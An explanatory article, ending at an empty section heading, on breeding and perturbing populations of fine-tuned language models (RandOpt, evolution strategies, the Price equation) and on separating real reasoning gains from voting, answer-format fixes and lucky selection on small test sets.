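# Can selection among fine-tuned language models improve how they reason?

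## Fine-tuned models as a population that can evolve

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A developer first trains the network on an enormous body of text to produce a base model. Anyone who has the weights can then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples or by rewarding good answers. Fine-tuning can adapt the model to mathematics, for example, or to a tone of voice.

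Fine-tuning takes little enough compute that one base model can have many descendants. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) report in *Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models* that Hugging Face, a site where people share models, hosts more than 170,000 specialised models. Because the descendants differ and anyone can test them, a researcher can work as a pigeon breeder does, scoring the models, keeping the best, copying or crossing them, and repeating the process. Each model here is a variant, the set of models is a population, and the score that determines which variants leave copies is their fitness.

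Evolving a population of fine-tuned models does raise test scores. Zhang and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 54.8% over the best model they started with. Better reasoning is harder to establish, because a test score can rise in several ways that don't change how a model approaches problems.

### What a variant consists of

One full copy of GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, takes up 350 gigabytes. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) avoided storing a full copy for each adapted model by freezing the base model and training only a small correction to it, called a LoRA adapter. Where the base model has a weight matrix $W_0$, the adapted model uses $W_0 + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices whose product has low rank. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, a rank-4 correction needs fewer than 100,000 numbers, compared with about 151 million in the full matrix.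 Correcting only some of GPT-3's matrices reduced the file for one adapted model to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted models and the shared base then fit in about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. These savings make populations of models practical. Zhang and colleagues bred theirs from ten adapters on one small Google model, and could reproduce their key experiments on a single consumer graphics card.

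We can also describe a variant by how its weights differ from the base model's. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) defined a task vector as the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights. Adding a multiple of this vector to the base weights strengthens or weakens the fine-tuned behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model, which reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%. The model still predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. A difference in weights can therefore transfer a behaviour between models without retraining. But toxicity is mostly a matter of what a model tends to write, and a way of reasoning may not transfer as well.

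Mutation creates a new variant by adding a random change to an existing variant's weights. Crossover combines two variants into a new one, usually by merging, which in the simplest case means averaging their weights. Zhang and colleagues weight the average by fitness, so the higher-scoring parent contributes more.

### Scoring

Breeding models requires a score that a computer can calculate thousands of times. For mathematics and programming, this score usually comes from a verifier, a program that returns 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The verifier does not grade the reasoning that led to the answer.

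Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next. Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves in one attempt, and pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, use pass@k to estimate which problems a model can solve at all. Pass@k is easy to confuse with voting, which takes the most common of several answers. If a model solves a problem on 5% of attempts and gives one particular wrong answer on 30%, it has a 99.4% chance of being right at least once in a hundred attempts, so the problem would almost certainly count as solved under pass@100. A vote among the same hundred answers would almost certainly be wrong.

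### Three conditions for evolution

In *The Units of Selection*, the evolutionary biologist Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and fitness is heritable, meaning that parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. Godfrey-Smith (2007) calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*. None of the conditions refers to genes, and Lewontin pointed out that a population would evolve whether the resemblance came from Mendelian inheritance or culture.

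Fine-tuned models vary considerably. Some of this variation comes from training on different data, but adding random noise to a model's weights is enough to produce it. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made 500 random changes to the weights of Qwen2.5 models, an open family from Alibaba, and ranked the results on seven tasks. The changes that helped most on one task tended to hurt on others, and this specialisation grew with the size of the model. The study shows variation in scores but does not establish that the variants approach problems differently.

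Some models reproduce more than others because of the breeder's selection rule. In Zhang and colleagues' scheme, a fixed top fraction survives automatically, and a random draw weighted by fitness fills the remaining places.

Copying a fine-tuned model's file reproduces every weight exactly, which is more than inheritance requires. Hendrycks (2023), who applies the same conditions to AI systems at large in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, notes that imitation or reuse of parts is enough. However, a copy can inherit its parent's traits without inheriting its fitness, and Lewontin's two versions of the condition differ on which is required. His 1985 version, quoted in the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, requires offspring to resemble their parents in their traits, while his 1970 version requires heritable *fitness*. If a variant came top because it guessed well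 on a short test, its copy will have identical weights but do no better than average on the next test, so selecting such variants achieves nothing.

A procedure can also use selection without evolution. Gan and Isola's method, RandOpt, makes thousands of random variants, keeps the best few dozen and combines their answers by vote. It doesn't make new variants from the ones it keeps, so improvements can't accumulate over generations.

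### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price, a chemist turned evolutionary theorist, published an equation that splits any change in a population's average trait into a part due to selection and a part due to imperfect copying:

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar{w}}$$

Here $z$ is the amount of the trait a variant has, $w$ is the number of copies it leaves, $\Delta z$ is the difference in the trait between a variant and its copies, and a bar marks an average. The covariance is positive when variants with more of the trait leave more copies. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, calls the covariance term "selection" and the other term "transmission".

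In a hypothetical population of four variants of one model, the trait is how often a variant checks its answer before giving it. Copying is imperfect, so each copy checks 5 percentage points less often than its parent.

| Variant | Checks its answer (z) | Copies left (w) | w × z | Each copy checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0 | 0 | – |
| B | 40% | 1 | 40 | 35% |
| C | 60% | 1 | 60 | 55% |
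| D | 80% | 2 | 160 | 75% |

The average of z is 50 and the average of w is 1, so dividing by $\bar{w}$ changes nothing. The covariance is the average of w × z minus the product of the two averages, or 260/4 − 50 = 15, so selection adds 15 points. The transmission term is the average of each variant's number of copies times the change of −5, or (0 − 5 − 5 − 10)/4 = −5. The net gain is therefore 10. Averaging the new generation directly gives the same result, since copies at 35, 55, 75 and 75 average 60. *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* discusses the case of a parent without offspring, like variant A, for which $\Delta z$ has no obvious value. This doesn't affect the sum, because A's w is zero.

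If copying had lowered z by 15 points instead of 5, the breeder would have gained nothing despite picking the right parents. Losses in transmission can cancel the gains from selection in other populations too. When z is fitness, the selection term is a variance, which cannot be negative, so any fall in average fitness must come from transmission. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) uses this to show that average fitness is guaranteed to rise only when mutation rates are very low. In the example, the variance of z also drops from 500 to 275 in one generation. If it reached zero, the covariance would be zero too, and selection could no longer change the average. Diversity collapse occurs when selection continues long enough to eliminate the differing strategies.

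Gardner is clear that the equation is an identity and can't be used to make forecasts. It follows from the definitions of its terms, so it holds for any population. It also doesn't show why a trait spreads. If variant D had left two copies because it writes neatly, and checking was merely correlated with neatness, the 15 points would be the same.

Papers also differ in what they treat as the population. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derive the same equation for training a single model by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. Their population is the model's possible outputs, and "reproduction" is a change in an output's probability. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) instead studies populations of whole trained models, and warns that its results about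 selection among models do not carry over to a single training run. It also describes its assumptions as more plausible for controlled populations of very small models than for the commercial market. Experiments that breed model variants are much closer to controlled populations than to the market.

### Selection by culture

For language models, culture may be a closer comparison than genetics. In cultural selection, ideas and techniques spread because people copy those who seem to do well. Unlike a gene, which passes once from parent to child, a technique can pass between any two people at any time. People can also learn from several teachers and deliberately change a technique when they see how to improve it.

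Populations of models allow all of this. A breeder can overwrite a weak variant with the weights of a strong one, which is the simplest way to copy success. Zhang and colleagues add a step they call succession, which moves each variant's weights towards the best variant so far and the best of the current round, and away from the worst. Each variant therefore learns from several models at once, including a bad example. An engineer or an AI agent can also modify a variant to fix a particular weakness, whereas mutations arise regardless of what would help.

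Fine-tuning differs from genetic inheritance because whatever a variant learns in training is stored in the same weights that get copied, whereas a pianist's children still have to learn to play. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares these two kinds of inheritance in a mathematical model of a population whose environment has just changed. With natural selection alone, adaptation can take arbitrarily long if individuals with the right behaviour start out rare, because selection can only spread what already exists. When offspring inherit what their parents learned, the time to adapt no longer depends on how rare those individuals were. Agents that also generate and test several modified versions of themselves adapt faster still, provided learning works well enough. But if they test those versions against the wrong target, more search leads them to the wrong behaviour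 sooner.

People also copy what is common, whatever its merits. *Statistical physics of language change inferred from time evolving maps* (2026) models the pull of locally common forms of speech separately from biases towards particular forms. Voting among language models is similar, since the most frequent answer wins. The comparison with culture is weakest on how faithfully skills are copied. A person has to reconstruct another's skill from what they see and hear, and loses some of it. A language model can learn this way too, by training on another's written solutions (distillation), but it can also be copied exactly, unlike a human brain.

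### Four ways to a higher score

A reasoning heuristic is a problem-solving method that recurs across problems with different content and makes a right answer more likely. Examples include checking an answer by substituting it back, working backwards from the goal, and trying a small case first. The fact that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees is not a heuristic, and neither is a format such as putting the answer in a box.

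Early AI researchers could inspect their heuristics directly. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat from the early 1980s that stored each heuristic as a piece of code it could rewrite and test. The user still had to remove unproductive heuristics by hand. A language model doesn't store its heuristics as separate pieces of code, so researchers can only infer them from the text it writes.

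A bred population may score higher than its base model because of a better heuristic, a corrected answer format, voting, or lucky selection on a small test.

Gains from answer format are the easiest to detect, by regrading the base model's answers with a checker that accepts the right number anywhere in the answer and seeing how much of the gain disappears. Gan and Isola did a version of this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, with 50 selected variants of a 3-billion-parameter model voting on each answer. The vote got 86.7% of the problems right. On 19.0% of all the problems, the base model had found the right answer but the strict checker had rejected its format. On another 12.3%, the base model was wrong and the vote was right, while on 0.7% the base model was right and the vote was wrong. Format therefore accounted for the largest share of the gain.

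The 12.3% figure compares fifty voters with one model, so it does not show that reasoning improved. Voting alone can raise a score. Gan and Isola had a single small model, which they had already trained, vote over repeated attempts, and its GSM8K score rose from 42.6% to 61.2% with no change to the weights. *Modular Norm RandOpt* (2026) distinguishes self-consistency, which votes over several lines of reasoning from one model, from RandOpt, which votes over models with different weights. Two comparisons separate the effect of selection from the effect of voting. The first is between the pass@1 of a single selected variant and the pass@1 of the base model. The second is between the population and the unselected base model, with the same number of votes for each.

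A variant can win selection by luck. Zhang and colleagues compute fitness on 200 problems. On a test of this size, a variant whose true accuracy is 50% will typically score 3.5 points above or below that. The best of forty such variants, all equally good and with independent errors, has an expected score between 57 and 58%, even though none has improved. As Gan and Isola point out about their own method, the top score on the selection set can only rise as more variants are tried. An inflated score will fall back when the winner is tested on fresh problems that played no part in choosing it. Zhang and colleagues do keep a separate test set, but their pseudocode scores the final variants on it and then updates the best one. Read literally, this means luck can inflate the test score too, though the notation may just be loose.

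If a gain remains with the lenient checker, a single attempt and fresh problems, the model has really improved. The improvement could still come from a newly learned fact or fewer arithmetic slips. To credit a heuristic, one has to read the reasoning and count how often the variant uses the heuristic compared with the base model, on problems unlike those used to select the variant. One also has to check whether accuracy drops when something prevents the heuristic's use. Reading the reasoning also catches right answers reached by wrong reasoning. Yue and colleagues manually checked the hardest GSM8K problems that their models had solved. For the base model, 24 of 25 such problems had at least one correct answer backed by sound reasoning, as did 5 of 6 on AIME24, a much harder competition set.

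Pass@k helps distinguish a new heuristic from more frequent use of an old one. If a variant's pass@1 rises while its pass@k at large k stays at the base model's level, the variant is most likely just using more often something the base model could already do. Solving problems that the base model never solves in hundreds of attempts would be evidence of a new heuristic.

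## Random weight changes: better reasoners, or more answers to vote over?

Adding random numbers to a model's weights is the easiest way to make variants, since it takes no training data and a computer can produce thousands in minutes. Some of them will outscore the model they came from. They may reason better, in which case further rounds of selection could build on them. Or they may just make different mistakes, in which case they are useful only for voting on answers, and a single model that answers the same question fifty times might do as well. For variants picked from one round of random noise, experiments in 2026 mostly support the second explanation. Methods that repeatedly incorporate the noise into the model do produce better single models, but they don't keep a population of variants.

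### How RandOpt works

RandOpt, the method of Gan and Isola, starts from the weights $\theta$ of a pretrained model. For each variant it draws a random seed, which generates one number per weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It multiplies these numbers, $\epsilon_i$, by a small noise scale $\sigma_i$ and adds them to the weights:

$$\theta_i = \theta + \sigma_i\,\epsilon_i$$

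Gan and Isola made N = 5,000 variants in their main experiments, with noise scales of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003. Every variant answered the same 200 training questions, and RandOpt kept the K = 50 with the highest scores. All 50 then answered each test question, and RandOpt used the most common answer as its final answer.

A seed regenerates its noise exactly, so storing a variant takes only two numbers, the seed and the scale. The variants are also independent, so a large cluster can score them all at once. A run with 2,000 variants of a model with 7 billion parameters (weights) took 3.2 minutes on 200 Nvidia chips. The total computation is still large. Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* that testing 5,000 variants on 200 questions means generating a million written solutions, and that using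 fifty voters multiplies the computation for every later question by fifty.

RandOpt works only on a model that has already learned a lot. It achieved almost nothing on an untrained network and failed on the smallest GPT-2. Gan and Isola reproduced this in a tiny network that predicts the next value of a curve. Adding noise to the weights produced useful variants after the network had trained on several kinds of curve. Without training, small changes to the weights had almost no effect on the predictions. After training on straight lines alone, the network predicted straight lines almost perfectly, so noise had nothing to improve.

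### How common the good variants are

Gan and Isola's name for a region crowded with good variants is a thicket. To measure the crowding, they define solution density as the probability that a random change raises the model's score $s$ by at least a margin $m$:

$$\delta(m) = P\left[s(\theta + \epsilon) \geq s(\theta) + m\right]$$

Among 500 random variants of each Qwen2.5 model, the share that matched or beat the original on GSM8K rose from 0% at 0.5 billion parameters to 64% at 32 billion. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to hit a target, the share rose from 8% to 60%. For example, the model might have to make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3, which it can do with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.

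A change that reshuffled which questions the model got right, without helping or harming it overall, would match or beat the original about half the time. So 64% could mean mostly that large models tolerate the noise. The density of variants that gain at least 5% also grows with model size, which is better evidence of improvement, although luck contributes to those gains too.

The other measure, spectral discordance, captures whether the same variants do well on every task. Gan and Isola ranked the 500 variants on each of $M = 7$ tasks and calculated the correlation $C_{jk}$ between the rankings for every pair of tasks. Discordance is 1 minus the average correlation:

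$$D = 1 - \frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{j \neq k} C_{jk}$$

The discordance $D$ would be 0 if the variants ranked in the same order on every task and 1 if the rankings were unrelated. It can exceed 1 if the rankings oppose each other, up to about 1.17 for seven tasks. $D$ grew steadily with model size, and Gan and Isola conclude that the variants around a large model are specialists.

Chance could explain the result here too. If all the variants were equally able, their rankings would be random and unrelated, and $D$ would be close to 1. In a small model, the noise badly damages some variants, and those do poorly on everything, which makes the rankings agree. Discordance could therefore rise with size simply because the noise damages larger models less.

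### One variant against fifty

RandOpt's gain on GSM8K came more from fixing answer formats (19.0% of all problems) than from solving new problems (12.3%). The vote scored 86.7%, which implies that the original Qwen2.5-3B scores about 56% with the strict checker and about 75% if correct numbers in the wrong format count. In Gan and Isola's main results, the same model starts at 79.8% and reaches 87.1%, so the gain is 31 points in one evaluation and 7 in the other. Format fixes also account for much of reinforcement learning's gain on the same problems.

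Comparing the single best variant (K = 1) with a vote of fifty (K = 50) helps show how much of the gain comes from better variants and how much from voting. *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training* (Zhang, Yang and Kasneci, 2026) reports both for five models on five tasks. Averaged over the 25 combinations, the single best variant beat the original model by 1.6 points, while the vote of fifty beat it by about 14. The contrast was starkest for Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model, on Countdown, where the original solved 10.8% of the puzzles, the best variant 10.7%, and the fifty variants together 63.6%.

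A panel that votes can be far more accurate than its members if their wrong answers rarely match. If five of the fifty variants find the right answer and the other 45 each give a different wrong one, the right answer wins with a tenth of the votes.

Estimates of how much one variant gains vary widely. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K, Gan and Isola's K = 1 result, as quoted by Cendra and colleagues, is 67.9%, compared with 58.8% for the original model and 76.4% for the vote. Zhang, Yang and Kasneci put the K = 1 result at 59.1%, which is hardly a gain.

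Gan and Isola also distilled the fifty variants into one model by training the original model on the variants' solutions. That model scored 74.9% on GSM8K, close to the vote's 76.4%, so a single model can achieve most of the gain from voting. But training on fifty solutions sampled from the unchanged model might have helped as much. Without that comparison, the experiment doesn't show that the random weight changes were needed.

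A fair test of the noise compares RandOpt with a vote of the same size by the original model. Gan and Isola ran this comparison and found that the original model did much worse. With OLMo-3-7B, whose training data are public, a vote over fifty samples solved 66.8% of Countdown puzzles, while RandOpt solved 85.0%.

Their baselines have at least one oddity, though. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, they list 30.8% for the vote over samples and 19.5% for pass@50. A vote can only be right if at least one sample is right, so pass@50 can't be lower than the vote on the same samples. The two figures must come from different samples or settings.

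### The same gain from a frozen model

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (October 2026), Dufour, Gardès and colleagues repeated the experiments using Gan and Isola's code and got similar gains. To find out how much of the network has to change, they then kept reducing the change until they weren't altering any weights.

A language model processes text through a stack of similar layers called decoder blocks. On Countdown, OLMo-3-7B solved 66.6% of puzzles without noise and 90.8% with noise added to all its weights and a vote over fifty answers. Adding noise to only one block, whichever it was, produced much of this gain. Dufour and colleagues also added noise to one component of the first block at a time, such as one of the matrices that decide which earlier words to attend to. Every component they tried gave at least 85% of the full gain, and several gave all of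 it. If the gain came from rare specialists whose weights all had to change together, changing one component should not have been enough.

Their last step left every weight alone. Before choosing a token (a word or piece of a word), a model calculates a raw score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. Dufour and colleagues gave each voter $i$ its own list of random numbers, one per token, and added the list to the logits $\ell$:

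$$\ell_i = \ell + \sigma\,\epsilon_i$$

The voter then always picked the token with the highest total. Its list stayed the same at every step and for every question, so it always boosted the same tokens. For OLMo-3-7B the scale was $\sigma = 2$, which raised the probability of a token that drew a 1, relative to one that drew a 0, by a factor of about 7.4. Selection and voting worked exactly as in RandOpt. Dufour and colleagues call the general recipe perturb-select-vote, and RandOpt is the version that perturbs the weights.

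The table gives their results for OLMo-3-7B, as percentages of problems solved.

| Method | Countdown | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, one answer | 66.6 | 63.3 |
| Average of 50 selected variants' weights, one answer | 68.4 | 62.0 |
| Noise on all weights, best 50 of 1,000 vote (of 2,000 on Countdown) | 90.8 | 74.7 |
| Noise on all weights, best 50 of 5,000 vote | 91.7 | 80.7 |
| Original model, 50 random samples vote | 92.1 | 77.7 |
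| Random output biases, best 50 of 1,000 vote | 90.7 | 81.3 |

The test used 300 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition math problems. Every kind of voting in the table beat a single answer by a wide margin, including voting over answers from the original model alone. The table doesn't establish which kind is best, because a score near 80% on 300 problems has a standard error of 2.3 points. On Countdown, fifty ordinary samples did as well as the best fifty of 5,000 noisy variants, which contradicts the weak baseline reported in the original study.

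Dufour and colleagues also ran a matched comparison with the original prompts and answer limits, using 5,000 candidates for each kind of noise. Weight noise and output biases were statistically indistinguishable on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Output biases were better on three and worse on three, and none of the three where they were worse involved a reasoning task. The original settings cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, and under them OLMo-3-7B solved 51.0% of MATH-500 without noise. It solved 63.3% with other settings, including a limit of 2,048 tokens, so cut-off answers may explain part of the low starting score.

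On nine of twelve combinations, using both kinds of noise did no better than using the stronger kind alone. If the two kinds led to different improvements, using both should have helped more than using one.

Dufour and colleagues give a mathematical reason for the similarity. Adding a small amount of random noise $\sigma\epsilon$ to the weights changes the logits by approximately $\sigma J\epsilon$, where $J$ is the matrix of each logit's sensitivity to each weight. At a noise scale of $\sigma = 0.001$, this approximation correctly predicted 89.7% of the cases in which noise changed the model's choice of token. The two methods still differ because the effect of weight noise, unlike that of the output bias, depends on the text so far. The experiments suggest that this flexibility contributed little on reasoning tasks.

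### Why a vote helps, and when selection matters

Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and each of two wrong answers 20% of the time. The most common answer leads by a margin $\gamma = 0.4$. For $K$ independent voters and $A$ possible answers, Dufour and colleagues prove that the vote returns the most common answer with probability at least

$$1 - (A - 1)\,e^{-K\gamma^2/2}$$

If fifty voters choose among three possible answers and each voter is right 60% of the time, the vote is right at least 96% of the time, although no voter has improved. On a problem where the most common answer is wrong, the vote is reliably wrong for the same reason.

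Selection can improve on this only if a voter's behaviour on the 200 selection questions carries over to new questions. Ordinary sampling draws new randomness at every token, so a sampler that scored well by luck has no advantage on new questions. A noisy set of weights or a fixed output bias stays the same across questions, so choosing the voters that scored well could help.

Selection seems to add little on strong models. *Modular Norm RandOpt* scales the noise separately for each part of the network. On GSM8K, a vote over 25 variants made this way, all of them kept, beat ordinary RandOpt's vote over the best 25 of 300. In a related comparison with ten voters, 85% of the advantage came from a better spread of right answers across problems, with fewer problems that no voter solved and more that five to nine of the ten solved.

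Selection matters more on weaker models, because many of the unselected answers are poor. With Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, ordinary sampling and voting scored 34.3% at its best setting, and RandOpt scored 37.4%. In the matched comparison, which used a fixed sampling setting, sampling scored 24.9%, selected weight noise scored 33.2% and selected output biases scored 40.4%.

A larger gap appeared on a chemistry task in which the model sorts reactions into ten types. Sampling with Qwen2.5-1.5B never got above 6.9%, and RandOpt got 24.9%. But selection had favored guessing the most common type, with no improvement in chemistry. The selected panel named that type for 76% of the reactions, and always naming it would have scored 31.9%. With 5,000 candidates, both kinds of noise scored exactly 31.9%.

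### What the reply leaves open

Dufour and colleagues show that RandOpt's gains don't require useful structure near a model's weights, but they write that they have not ruled out such structure. Their language experiments stop at 7 billion parameters, while Gan and Isola found the highest solution density at 32 billion. Weight noise also did somewhat better than output biases on some other tasks, including ordering the sentences of a story. The proportional approximation gets worse as the noise grows. At a scale of 0.004 it predicted only 47.2% of the changed tokens, and Gan and Isola used a larger scale, 0.005, to measure density and discordance. The reply therefore explains RandOpt's votes better than it explains those measurements.

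A fixed output bias could also change how a model reasons. A voter biased towards words such as "check" or "suppose" might write a different kind of solution. Only counting the heuristics in the written solutions could show whether this happens.

*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (November 2026) gives some evidence that real experts exist. It re-scores noisy variants twenty at a time, and an average of 20% of them qualify as experts on GSM8K across 18 models. These experts solve problems that models also learn to solve through ordinary training. The gains appeared on a part of GSM8K that wasn't used to choose the experts, so lucky selection can't explain them. Noise found no expert for three behaviours labelled French, pirate and grumpy critic, which only a narrow range of weights produces. Random noise can therefore sometimes find a better single model, but most of the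 apparent improvements don't hold up.

### How much of a winner's score is luck

Even if noise never improved a model, the best of 5,000 variants would look impressive. Take a variant that solves 66.6% of problems, like OLMo-3-7B on Countdown, and test it on 200 questions. If each question is an independent draw, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.666 \times 0.334}{200}} \approx 0.033$$

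or 3.3 percentage points. Now test 5,000 equally good variants and keep the top 50, which is the top 1%. In a normal distribution, the top 1% lies on average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. The selected variants would therefore look about 9 points better than they are, and the very best about 12.

Variants of one model differ less than this, because they share most of their answers. All of them solve the easy questions and all of them fail the hardest, so those questions can't separate them. Suppose that every variant gets 100 of the 200 questions right and 34 wrong, and that the other 66 are coin flips. The average score is still about 66.5%, but only the 66 uncertain questions produce any spread:

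$$\frac{\sqrt{66 \times 0.25}}{200} \approx 0.020$$

The standard deviation falls to 2.0 points, and the top 1% now look 5.4 points better than they are. The overall difficulty of the 200 questions also doesn't affect the ranking, because all the variants answer the same ones.

Dufour and colleagues measured spreads of mostly 2 to 3 points among variants with noise in one component, which luck alone could produce. For OLMo-3-7B on Countdown, the best variant beat the original by 11 points on the selection questions but by only 2.4 points on new ones, so about a fifth of its apparent advantage carried over. On 200 new questions, selected variants averaged 69.7%, randomly chosen variants 69.4% and the original 67.7%. The noise seems to have helped slightly, and choosing among variants added 0.3 points.

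Cendra and colleagues found where selection stops working. They ranked 200 variants of Qwen2.5-1.5B by their scores on the GSM8K selection questions, then tested all of them on two other sets. Up to a selection score of about 80%, variants that scored higher also did better on the other sets. Between 80% and 88%, accuracy on both other sets stayed flat, so the last eight points were luck.

Scoring variants on more questions reduces the problem. When Cendra and colleagues used 1,000 questions instead of 200, the worst of nine runs improved from about 68.2% to 70.6% on held-out problems, and the best from 71.0% to 73.5%. But quadrupling the number of questions only halves the standard error, and every variant has to answer each extra question.

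### Looking for one strong variant

If strong variants exist but are rare, a better search might find them. Cendra and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to decide which variant to test next. To make this manageable, they limited the search to 64 random directions in weight space and the size of the step.

Testing 200 variants this way gave single models about as good as the best of RandOpt's 1,000. Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 61.5% to 67.8% on GSM8K with one attempt per problem and no vote, and from 12.2% to 15.1% on Countdown. On MATH-500, the variants the search chose had the highest selection scores at both model sizes tested but did slightly worse on the test than the original model. When no nearby variant is really better than the original, a more efficient search is only better at finding variants that score well in selection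 by luck.

Qwen2.5-3B solves 15.5% of Countdown puzzles on Cendra and colleagues' test. Nine of their ten searches found variants that solved 21.3% or less, but the tenth found one that solved 34.5%. Its selection score was also ten points above the next best, so the result was not due to a lucky draw of questions. They could not find that region of weight space again, even when they searched the same 64 directions. A random change can therefore more than double a model's accuracy on a task, but this variant looks like a rare find rather than one of many good variants near the original model.

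Another option is to combine many variants into one model. A plain average of their weights doesn't work, as the table for OLMo-3-7B shows. The noise in different variants is unrelated, so averaging fifty of them shrinks it about sevenfold and returns nearly the original model. Zhang, Yang and Kasneci's method, CoRP, instead gives more weight to variants that score well and less to those that differ from the rest, then scales the averaged change back up to a useful size. It accepts the new model only if the gain holds on questions it has not used, and can then repeat the process starting from that model.

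With 500 variants, Zhang, Yang and Kasneci gained an average of 8.1 points over the original models in a single attempt. Llama-3.1-8B went from 10.8% to 42.3% on Countdown, where the best single variant had gained nothing. The selected variants must therefore have contained some shared information about which way to move the weights, even though each was little better than the original. The researchers found a repeatable average direction in only 10 of 25 combinations of model and task, but in all 25 the high scorers varied along a shared set of directions.

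### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies (ES) use the same kind of noise but apply it over hundreds of rounds. The method dates from the mid-1960s. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, were the first to fine-tune all the weights of a language model with billions of parameters this way. Each round has four steps:

1. Make N variants by adding random noise $\epsilon_n$, scaled by $\sigma$, to the current weights.
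2. Score every variant on the training questions. Each variant always picks its most likely token, so any difference in score comes from the weights.
3. Convert the scores to $Z_n$, the number of standard deviations above or below the round's average.
4. Move the current weights by the average of the noise, with each variant's noise weighted by its $Z_n$.

In symbols, with a step size $\alpha$:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} Z_n\,\epsilon_n$$

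A variant that scores above average moves the weights towards its noise, and one that scores below average moves them away from it. An average variant has no effect. Bad variants are therefore as informative as good ones, unlike in pigeon breeding, where birds that don't breed contribute nothing to the next generation.

No variant in ES survives the round. The program subtracts each variant's noise after scoring it, and the next round starts from one updated model with fresh noise, so the line of descent has only one member per generation. Two variants that solved a problem by different methods can't start separate lineages, because the update blends their noise into the same weights. Selection can't use up the variation, since the program adds the same amount of noise every round. In these respects ES is closer to ordinary training than to breeding, as the weighted sum estimates the direction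 in which the score rises fastest. RandOpt does keep its variants, but it never breeds from them.

Qiu and colleagues needed only 30 variants per round, while earlier work on far smaller networks had used 10,000 or more. On Countdown, they compared ES with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods. Across seven models, ES raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 points, PPO by 17.9 and GRPO by 21.4. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, went from 0.1% to 14.4% with ES and stayed below 1% with the other two.

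Other groups have confirmed that ES works, but not that it beats reinforcement learning. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared ES with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on four mathematical tasks with two small models. GRPO scored higher in seven of eight comparisons, usually by 3 or 4 points. Results for Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown differ greatly between studies.

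| Study | Original model | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | 0.7 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Gan and Isola | 6.7 | 27.5 | 44.2 |
| Abdi and colleagues | – | 56.4 | 53.0 |
| *Modular Norm RandOpt* | 12.4 | – | 35.7 |

GRPO's score almost quadruples between the first study and the third, so the earlier advantage of ES was probably due in large part to a weak GRPO run. The original model's score also varies, from 0.7% to 12.4%, although its weights are the same. That difference must come from the prompts, puzzles and answer checkers, and part of any method's gain on Countdown may come from learning what the checker accepts.

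ES still improves a single model that answers each problem once, which RandOpt mostly fails to do. *Modular Norm RandOpt* compares the two directly with 3,000 variants each. The best single RandOpt variant solved 16.2% of Countdown puzzles and 64.4% of GSM8K, while ES reached 35.7% and 73.1%. Taking many small steps produced a better model than picking the best of many random jumps. We can't tell from these accuracies whether the better model has a new heuristic or uses an old one more reliably.

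*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduces EGGROLL, a method that allows larger populations, in the hundreds of thousands. It replaces the full noise matrix with a product of two thin ones, $E = AB^{\top}/\sqrt{r}$, where $r$ is the rank. LoRA adapters are small for the same reason. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, rank-1 noise takes 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. Each variant can then move in only a few directions, but the sum over a large population can move the weights in any direction.

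Such thin noise should make the estimate of where to move only slightly less precise. Under a simplified model of how scores depend on the weights, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculate in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that it adds only 0.098% to the sampling variance at a width of 4,096. EGGROLL tests each noise matrix twice, once added and once subtracted. Kaya and Hashemi found a way to test it once, with the same running time. In 14 comparisons on models of up to 14 billion parameters, their method did better in 11 and significantly worse in none.

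### What evolution strategies forget

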